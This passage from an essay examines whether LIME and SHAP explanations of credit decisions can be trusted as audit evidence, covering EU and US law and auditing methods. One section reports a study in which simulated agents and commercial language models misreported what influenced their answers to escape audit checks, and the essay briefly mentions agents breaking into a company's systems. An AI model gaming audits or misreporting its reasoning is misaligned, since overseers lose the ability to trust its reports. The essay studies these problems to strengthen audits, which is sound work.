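The networks had only two layers of 16 units each. The bank has to prove every prediction on every altered copy, so a larger model would require much more computation. The researchers also had to round the weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

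### What a valid proof leaves open

ExpProof shows that the bank ran the stated procedure on the committed model. If that model contains a disguise, LIME will describe the harmless rule, and the proof will still be valid. Yadav and colleagues say their system can't stop an owner from training a model to produce innocuous explanations, and that preventing this would require a further proof about how the owner trained the model. A more robust explainer inside the proof would also help, but the bank would then have to prove the steps of a data generator or a projection as well.

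The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were well chosen. The shared random number prevents the bank from picking altered copies, but the applicant's recorded income could still be wrong, and the cases an auditor sees could be atypical. If someone extended the system to SHAP, a proof of correct arithmetic still wouldn't show that the reference sample was a fair comparison. The bank could also have committed to the most flattering settings.

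Committing to an assumption has the same weakness. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that a lender publish a diagram of how features influence one another and the decision, with each path marked as permitted or forbidden. Every decision comes with a signed record tied to that diagram, and a chain of cryptographic fingerprints reveals later changes to the records. The system measures harm as the share of people whose decision would change if their gender were different and affected the decision only through the forbidden paths.

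The scheme assumes that whoever issues the records is honest, and its measure of harm depends on the diagram. In a test with synthetic loan applicants, a model that discriminated directly by gender approved 45 per cent of the men and 16 per cent of the women. Its measured harm was 0.430 with the correct diagram. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left the direct path from gender to the decision out of the diagram, the measured harm fell to 0.012, the same as for a model without discrimination.

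## What the law asks an explanation to show

An explanation for refusing a loan can help the applicant understand what happened, give their lawyer reasons precise enough to dispute, or give a regulator evidence that the lender obeys the law. It can do one of these without doing the others. "Your income was too low" is easy to understand, but it is hard to contest without knowing what income would have been enough, and it gives a regulator no evidence of how the lender treats women.

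### Automated refusals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data.

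Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her information, including a score, that contradicted the decision by making her credit standing look very good.

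An expert for the Vienna court handling the case concluded that the customer should receive her data, the formula, the value each factor had contributed, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also concluded that the agency should list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. The court worried that without some means of checking, any company could give out false information and the right would be worthless.

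The Court of Justice ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, even if the model is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it could be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

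The words "actually applied" make accuracy part of the duty. The agency must explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it reported to the customer. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list or rule that she must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself.

The suggestion about different data lets the company choose which change to report. Suppose the bank with the crude credit model approves every score above zero. The refused woman has an income of 0.5 and a score of −0.85. The bank would have approved her with an income above 9, eighteen times her own, or a man with exactly her income, whose score would be 0.95. Both statements are true, but the bank would much rather make the first. A letter that mentioned only income would probably still breach the ruling, because it would hide that the decision used her gender, but she would have no way of noticing.

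### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give more detail, saying its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the refusal, because it normally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice held that a country can't settle the conflict in advance with a general rule like this. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see, though the person should not be left with nothing.

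This lets the authority see much more than the applicant can. Article 58 lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority must check that the company's explanation is true. The Court's answer mentions only the balancing of interests, so the ruling does not require an authority to test the explanation against the model, though it may do so.

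These GDPR rules may change. As of August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a draft regulation that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### Two duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a credit model from a software company is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is both. The duties relevant here apply to high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

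Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover the system's ability to produce information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", and it prescribes no method. The provider owes this information to the bank as deployer, not to the bank's customers.

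The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives a person whom a decision significantly harms the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. These must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 13, this article does not contain the word "correct". But an explanation that misstated the main elements could hardly be meaningful, so a court would probably interpret the duty as requiring accuracy, much as the Court of Justice did with the GDPR.

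The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A customer who is refused a loan by a computer, with no human involved, would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer makes the decision based on the system's output. According to a legal commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme, the new right is therefore likely to have limited practical effect, given the older GDPR right.

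As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 13 yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the Act was due to apply. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

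Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not move. Formally, applicants already have the right. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk will not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of systems already on the market by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is therefore doubtful whether an applicant whom a bank refused in December 2026 could enforce Article 86.

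Under Article 11, which the Omnibus also postponed, the provider must write separate technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and enables authorities to assess it. National market surveillance authorities check compliance, and for a bank's credit model the authority will usually be the financial supervisor. They can examine the documentation and the training data, and under strict conditions the source code. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work, but the applicant receives none of this material. The Act also provides for fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request.

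### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US duty is much older and comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race and sex. The Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A statement that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

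The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't have to state how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

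The commentary doesn't insist on one way of selecting the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones for scoring systems. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These can give different answers. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
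|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Debt | 30 | 40 | 42 |
| Years in job | 10 | 18 | 15 |

The largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when the comparison is with the average for all applicants, but in debt (12 points) when it is with the average for those who just passed. Because this model simply adds up points, the shortfalls equal the SHAP scores with the sign reversed, and the two averages correspond to two choices of reference data. US law has thus long allowed the main reason for a refusal to depend on the comparison group, which the lender chooses. The commentary also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results, a test that is clear for a sum of points but not for a model in which the factors interact.

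The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which covers complex algorithms, it concluded that a lender isn't excused from the duty because its model is too opaque to explain. It warned in a footnote that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders may not tick reasons on its sample form when none of them accurately describes why they refused the applicant.

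Neither circular is a safe basis for an argument now. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. It appears to have withdrawn the 2023 circular at the same time, since WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists "multiple guidance items" on refusal notices and complex credit models among the withdrawals. The bureau might reinstate some of the documents after a review, but nobody should rely on them or enforce them in the meantime, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025).

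Withdrawing the circulars did not change the duty they interpreted, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, notes that the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and did not dispute the analysis in any of them. The bureau's later proposal to amend Regulation B, from November 2025, concerned other matters, chiefly whether lenders are liable for neutral policies that hurt one group more than another. Lenders have lost only an official warning, specific to AI, that an approximate explanation may not be accurate enough.

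### Financial supervisors on SHAP and LIME

Supervisors treat that subject as part of the risks a bank runs by relying on models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' personal views, acknowledges that explainability tools can produce unfaithful, unstable or misleading explanations, and that there is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct. It cites Lakkaraju and Bastani, as well as Bordt and colleagues, on the risk of deliberate manipulation.

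There is less binding guidance on explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six documents on model risk from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that only a couple mention it explicitly. Most address it indirectly, for example by requiring a bank to document a model's logic and limitations and to have people who did not develop the model validate it. This is difficult when the model belongs to a supplier who won't reveal how it works. In a 2024 UK survey that the paper cites, half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

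Insurance supervisors have come closest to naming a method. In July 2025, their international association published guidance suggesting that insurers could be allowed to use complex AI on condition that they use explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools are too weak, the insurer could consider a simpler model. Under the guidance, auditors and supervisors should also receive fuller technical information than policyholders.

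Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors require several explanation methods for complex models, since one may not be informative enough. Banks would have to report every result, to prevent explanation shopping. They could also use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it clearly outperforms simpler ones, provided they adopt safeguards such as human oversight and frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether its outputs stay consistent. Because those tests don't examine explanations, a model with consistent outputs would pass even if its attributions had been manipulated to hide what drives those outputs.

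### One explanation for several purposes

| Rule | Method | Accuracy | Who explains | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | None named | Required | Controller | Data protection authority, courts |
| AI Act, Article 13 | None named | Required | Provider, to the deployer | Market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None named | Implied at most | Deployer | Market surveillance authority, courts |
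| US credit law | Two accepted for scoring systems, neither compulsory | Required | Lender | Federal agencies, courts |
| Insurance supervisors' guidance (2025) | Shapley values and LIME as options | Insurer should recognise the tools' limits | Insurer | Insurance supervisor |

In every row, the company with something to lose writes the explanation. The person who receives it normally can't test it without help from a court or an authority.

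The rules also differ in what they expect the recipient to do with the explanation. A US refusal letter mainly informs. An applicant who reads "length of residence" learns which factor counted, but not how long would have been long enough. The Court of Justice, by contrast, said the main purpose of the information under Article 15 is to let people contest a decision. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) likewise says the explanation under Article 86 is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. An explanation that people can use to contest a decision has to give reasons specific enough that they could be wrong.

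Letters to individuals are poor proof of compliance, even when accurate. A lender that approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women could give every refused woman a true reason, such as her debt or her short time in a job, and no single letter would show the gap. A lender that refused a woman because of her gender and said so in the letter would be admitting to a breach of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

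## Whether a manipulable explanation can serve as audit evidence

A regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination may start with the explanations the bank has already sent to its applicants. Bordt and colleagues argue that these are close to worthless as evidence. Their argument covers any explanation that someone computes after a decision has been made about one person, such as a LIME or SHAP attribution. It has four premises:

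1. The party that provides the explanation and the party that receives it have opposing interests.
2. The provider can choose among many defensible explanations.
3. No true explanation exists against which anyone could compare them.
4. Checking an explanation requires access to the model, and an examiner with that access can test the decisions directly.

They conclude that in a dispute such explanations are "either trivial or harmful". The harmful ones can make a decision look objective and justified when it is not.

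### Opposing interests and missing ground truth

People trust a human expert's explanations partly because an expert who keeps misleading them loses their trust. But an applicant refused by a bank usually gets one explanation and may never deal with the bank again. An honest explanation could also help her contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to give her one she can't use.

One objection is that a bank deals with the same regulator for years and faces penalties for false explanations. Another is that Bordt and colleagues treat a model's developer and its user as a single party, but a bank that buys a credit model may be liable for the model's decisions and so has good reason to look for bias that the developer missed or hid. However, penalties deter only falsehoods that someone can prove, so they do little to stop a bank from choosing the most convenient of several accurate explanations.

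In the experiments, different methods, settings and models gave different explanations, which supports the claim that the bank has this choice. A regulator could prescribe the method, the settings and the reference data, but the bank would still control the model, including its behaviour on artificial inputs. How much the bank could still change the explanation depends on the data. Sharma and colleagues searched for accurate models with a different explanation and found none for about a third of their datasets.

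Bordt and colleagues give two reasons why no true explanation exists. First, a model uses only the features in its data, so if smoking caused a patient's disease but the records contain only age and blood pressure, no explanation of the model can include smoking. Second, even among those features, there is no unique way to divide the credit for a complicated function's output. They compare this to clustering data, where it makes no sense to ask which of two reasonable groupings is more correct.

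But an explanation can be false even when there is no single true explanation. "The decision would have been the same if you were a man" is either true or false of a model, and an auditor can find out which with one query. When LIME attributes a decision to income but the disguised model used only gender, the attribution is wrong about how the model treats real applicants. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable explanations. An owner can therefore use their premise to defend a choice among accurate statements, but not to defend explanations that make false predictions. Auditors should ask for explanations that yield testable predictions.

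### Whether access makes explanations redundant

Suppose an examiner can send the bank's model any application and see both the decision and the explanation. She can check whether the two are consistent. Bordt and colleagues say she should instead ignore the explanations and compare the approval rates for men and women on a set of applications she chose herself. They add that even with the source code and training data, she could check that the bank had implemented its explainer properly, but not that its explanation was the correct one.

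This argument doesn't help people who have no such access. Applicants could pool their decisions and explanations and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases they would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should hold in a region around the applicant. Checking the rule means counting how often it mispredicts the decisions for other people in that region.

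The number of cases needed to test an explanation grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the region it covers. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, a pool of a million cases contains on average one person on whom to test it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with *d* features in which any locally linear explanation of certain points either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that limit is about one person in 1.2 billion.

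The example is artificial, and they think pooling can work for tables with few features if the explanations cover large regions. Their proof doesn't apply to SHAP because SHAP specifies no region. Passing the check would also be only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match nearby decisions and still mislead. An auditor who can query the model near the applicant doesn't face this shortage of cases but, as Bordt and colleagues say, can also test for discrimination directly.

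Another objection is that explanations reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For a linear score with 20 features, an auditor needs 21 queries to find all the weights from the outputs alone, but only one if the answer includes a truthful gradient. *XAudit* (2022) reports that every type of explanation it tested significantly reduced the average number of queries, though the worst-case savings vary greatly between methods. It leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work. An auditor could still treat the bank's explanation as a hypothesis, use the weights it implies to predict decisions, and test those predictions on new applications.

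Comparing approval rates can also miss unequal treatment. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe a lender that approves two applicants who are identical except for their group, but penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. An examiner with query access can find this too, by raising the debt on matched pairs of applications and comparing how far the scores fall. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is very close to an attribution, but say the important point is that the examiner, not the owner, designs and runs the test.

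The argument against using manipulable explanations as audit evidence is strongest when a model's owner offers the explanation in its own defence. It is much weaker when an auditor computes the attributions or when the explanation counts against the owner.

### Explanations as a likelihood ratio

The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when a claim is true than when it is false. For an explanation that doesn't mention race, which we can call clean, the likelihood ratio is

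$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{fair model})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{biased model})}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of fair models get a clean explanation, as do 10 per cent of biased models whose owners explain them honestly. If owners are honest, a clean explanation is then 9 times as likely for a fair model as for a biased one, so it multiplies the odds that the model is fair by 9. An explanation that flags race is also 9 times as likely for a biased model (90 per cent) as for a fair one (10 per cent).

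Now suppose that the owners of half the biased models disguise them, and that a disguise produces a clean explanation 85 per cent of the time. Biased models then get clean explanations in 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 85 = 47.5 per cent of cases, and the ratio falls to 90/47.5, or about 1.9. The last two columns of the table show how likely a model is to be biased, given each kind of explanation and assuming that 20 per cent of all models are biased.

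| Biased models with a disguise | Ratio for a clean explanation | Ratio for a flag | Chance of bias after a clean explanation | Chance of bias after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 3% | 69% |
| Half | 1.9 | 5.25 | 12% | 57% |
| All | 1.06 | 1.5 | 19% | 27% |

The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how many owners would disguise a model, but a success rate of 85 per cent is realistic for some settings. In experiments by Slack and colleagues, SHAP failed to rank the protected feature first in 84 or 85 per cent of cases on two datasets with one decoy, and LIME failed more often.

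Manipulation weakens flags less than clean explanations as evidence, because owners have a reason to make biased models look fair but no reason to make fair models look biased. If every biased model has a disguise that works 85 per cent of the time, a clean explanation can be at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as likely for a fair model as for a biased one, however good the explainer is. The corresponding ratio for a flag has no such limit. If a better explainer wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of fair models, a flag would be 15 times as likely for a biased model as for a fair one, even with every biased model disguised.

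Collecting more clean explanations from the same model helps less than an auditor might expect. If the same percentages apply independently to each applicant and half the biased models are disguised, ten clean explanations in a row have a ratio of only 3.5. An auditor who assumed that all owners were honest would raise 9 to the tenth power and get about 3.5 billion.

A flag is not proof, because conditional Shapley values can give gender a high score even when the model uses only income. A model owner who did not try to deceive anyone may also produce the most flags.

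The burden of proof determines which kind of explanation matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a statistical test in which the null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a bank complies, the regulator has to find evidence that it doesn't, and an explanation that flags a problem can help. If the bank has to show that its model is fair, it will offer explanations that show no problem, which are weaker evidence.

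### The danger of checking only what an explanation admits

Because flags are more informative, an auditor might investigate only the explanations that mention race. That would reward owners whose explanations never mention it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse the same problem for language models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer.

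An auditor can check such a report by replacing one part several times and counting how often the answer changes. If the true share of changes is Δ, the model reports *p*, and the auditor tries *n* replacements, the expected penalty for that part is

$$(p-\Delta)^2+\frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The first term penalizes a false report. The second comes from measurement error and applies even to a truthful report. With Δ = 0.5 and three replacements, the penalty is 0.083 for a truthful report and 0.333 for a report of zero, but only if the auditor checks that part. If the auditor divides the checks in proportion to the reported importance, a model that reports zero for everything is never checked and receives no penalty.

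Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. Under proportional checking, it reported 63 per cent of influences truthfully and set the rest to zero. When the checks didn't depend on the report, it reported all of them truthfully. Reserving 10 per cent of the checking budget for parts chosen regardless of the report raised the truthful share to about 98 per cent. Adding a bonus for each reported influence instead made the agent exaggerate the influence of parts that had no effect.

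The evidence from real language models is weaker. Five commercial models overwhelmingly chose to report nothing under proportional checking when they were shown the expected payoffs, but they adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. However, a bank's lawyers could work out the payoffs themselves, so an auditor should check some cases at random as well as those with suspicious explanations.

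### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and details of how the owner uses the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to operating records, such as logs, without access to the model's internals. In a discrimination case, those records may be more useful than a few internal signals.

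| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's explanations | Grounds for investigation, if they mention a protected feature | Whether a clean explanation is true |
| Black-box queries | Gaps between groups; whether changing gender alone changes a decision | Rare failures; whether real applicants get the same answers |
| The full model | Whether it contains a hidden rule; attributions with settings the auditor chose | Whether the bank uses this model; who applies to the bank |
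| Training data and live decisions | Where a bias came from; how the bank treated real people | Whether the records are complete and unaltered |

Cen and Alur think auditors should have at least black-box access. It reveals no code or data, still works after the owner changes the model, and allows tests on hypothetical people. The system's outputs are also direct evidence of how it behaves. Casper and colleagues consider such access too limited for a rigorous audit, because a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. They also note that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the outputs for those cases alone.

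With full access, an auditor can search for evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if the model's internal signals contained no information that separates men from women, the model could not treat them differently. In practice, the auditor can show only that a particular search found no such information, and the search tools are still imperfect. Casper and colleagues also count gradient-based explanations as an advantage of full access, but this advantage is limited because the owner can retrain a model to display almost any gradient map. Full access is more useful for looking for a detector that recognises test inputs, or for running the model on inputs the owner never sees.

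Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps with two auditing tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit more than 3,000 simple classifiers with five inputs each. In the first task, the probe used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

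A gap in approval rates is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor measures it more precisely by testing more cases. If a bank approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, an auditor who tests 100 of each will measure the gap with a margin of error of about 14 points. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 4 points. Seeing the model's weights reduces the margin only if the auditor can use them to run more cases.

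In the second task, the developer sometimes returned the classifier's answer to a different input, and the probe had to detect the false answers. The probe's score was the chance that it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Given only the prediction, it scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. Averaged over all settings, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The resulting score of about 0.69 is high enough to be useful for screening but too low to justify an accusation. The developer in this test also did not try to falsify the internal signals separately.

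Goyal and colleagues used tiny synthetic classifiers, so their numbers won't apply to a bank's model, but the contrast between the tasks probably will. An auditor should ask for more answers if they trust the ones they get, and for other kinds of evidence if they don't.

Training data, internal test results and design documents can show why a model is biased and whether its owner knew. They might reveal, for example, that the bank had rejected a fairer model of equal accuracy. Live decisions show what happened to real people, including any changes that staff made to the model's recommendations. But a gap between men and women in live decisions doesn't show its cause, since the applicants may have had different incomes. An auditor needs to query the model to separate the effect of gender from that of income.

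Adding material to an audit report doesn't necessarily strengthen its case. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) distinguishes access from usable evidence and examines whether audit reports rely on internal evidence that belongs to a different case. Reports could misuse attributions in the same way, because a chart of attribution scores looks relevant whichever model it came from.

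Model owners object that access exposes trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the owner's premises, or run analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, with confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Financial supervisors can often demand access by law, but outside auditors of the leading AI developers mostly can't. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access still depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues give an example in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

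### Tampering with the data an auditor sees

Direct tests have the same weakness as explanations if the model's owner controls the answers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proves this for an auditor who can query a model only through an interface that the owner runs. Answers that are consistent with one another and satisfy the fairness threshold look just like those of a fair model, so sending more queries through the same interface doesn't help.

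A second source that the owner doesn't control, such as the decisions customers actually received, can reveal the difference. The two sources don't have to match perfectly. If the auditor has to guess people's gender from their first names and is right 94.2 per cent of the time, even an honest owner's answers would conflict with the auditor's records in about 7 of 127 cases. The auditor would therefore raise an alarm only if more than about a dozen cases conflicted.

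In a simulation with census data, a dishonest platform changed 32 per cent of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones when it answered the auditor. The auditor cross-checked 127 cases, out of a total budget of 750 queries, and reportedly detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The paper's formula implies almost certain detection at these settings, because it applies the 32 per cent rate to all the cross-checked cases, which would produce about 43 conflicts. A real auditor's success would depend on how many altered cases the second source happened to include.

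The auditor must also estimate the accuracy of the name-guessing from independent data, because an owner who supplied that figure could understate it and pass off the altered answers as wrong guesses. The second source must also be genuine, so if the auditor collects it by posing as a customer, the owner must not be able to recognise the auditor.

Sometimes the owner supplies a sample of past decisions instead of answering queries. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, found that an owner who controls the sample can sometimes make a discriminatory model look compliant and still pass statistical tests of whether the sample is representative. They recommend that auditors combine several tests, refuse to let the owner choose the sample, and above all demand large samples.

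In the census data, the less favoured group received favourable predictions at 0.30 times the other group's rate. A sample containing a tenth of the records could show a ratio as high as 0.54 without being detected by any test, but one containing a fifth could reach only 0.42. Both ratios are far below 0.8, a common threshold for compliance. On another income dataset, the true ratio was 0.67, and samples of either size could exceed 0.8 undetected. Larger samples therefore expose severe discrimination more reliably than borderline cases. Lafargue and colleagues assume that a supervisory authority can inspect the full dataset, but such an authority could calculate the ratio itself from all the records.

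### Direct tests and interpretable models

The likelihood ratio also lets an auditor compare explanations with direct tests. Suppose an auditor checks the decisions for 200 men and 200 women, and passes the model if the approval rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. A model that approves half of each group will pass about 95 per cent of the time. One that approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women will pass about 2 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 46 in favour of the fair model, compared with 9 for a clean explanation from an honest owner.

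Disguising the explanation doesn't affect this test, because the gap remains in the decisions, but falsifying the decision records does. If the owners of half the biased models supply false records that pass as often as a fair model's, the ratio falls from 46 to about 2. The main advantage of direct tests is that an auditor can use records the owner doesn't control.

A gap in approval rates between men and women doesn't show whether the bank used gender, whether the difference has a lawful justification, or why the bank refused a particular woman. Changing only the gender on an application tests whether the bank used gender directly, but doesn't detect a model that infers it from other features. An auditor can look for such proxies by comparing applicants who are similar in everything that may lawfully count. Attributions can suggest which features to examine, provided the auditor doesn't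 rule out a feature because its score is low.

Interpretable models avoid part of the problem. If a lender adds up published points for income, debt and years in a job, the table of points is the model, so nobody needs a separate explanation. A refused applicant can add up her own points and check whether the total matches the decision, which she can't do with a SHAP chart. If many applicants find that their totals don't match, they have good evidence that the lender uses a different rule.

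Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. Redundant features could still make gender look unimportant, as they did in the bank's three-weight credit model, and a points table could use postcode as a stand-in for race. Bordt and colleagues also warn that requiring simple models could hold back innovation. Where a points table predicts about as well as a complex model, that drawback is small, and a regulator has little reason to accept explanations of the complex model instead.

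### Real cases

None of the studies cited in this section documents a company manipulating an attribution to mislead an auditor. The experiments show that attributions can be manipulated on public datasets, usually with models the researchers built themselves.

Related problems have occurred in practice, though none of these cases involved a manipulated attribution. In the Austrian credit case, the agency gave the customer information that contradicted its decision. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* cites discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These discrepancies concern access to data and don't prove that anyone intended to deceive. Volkswagen was proven to have used software in its cars to cheat an official emissions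 test.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that manipulation is rare. Successful manipulation would leave the explanations looking normal, and few outsiders have had enough access to detect it. We would therefore expect few or no documented cases even if manipulation were fairly common.
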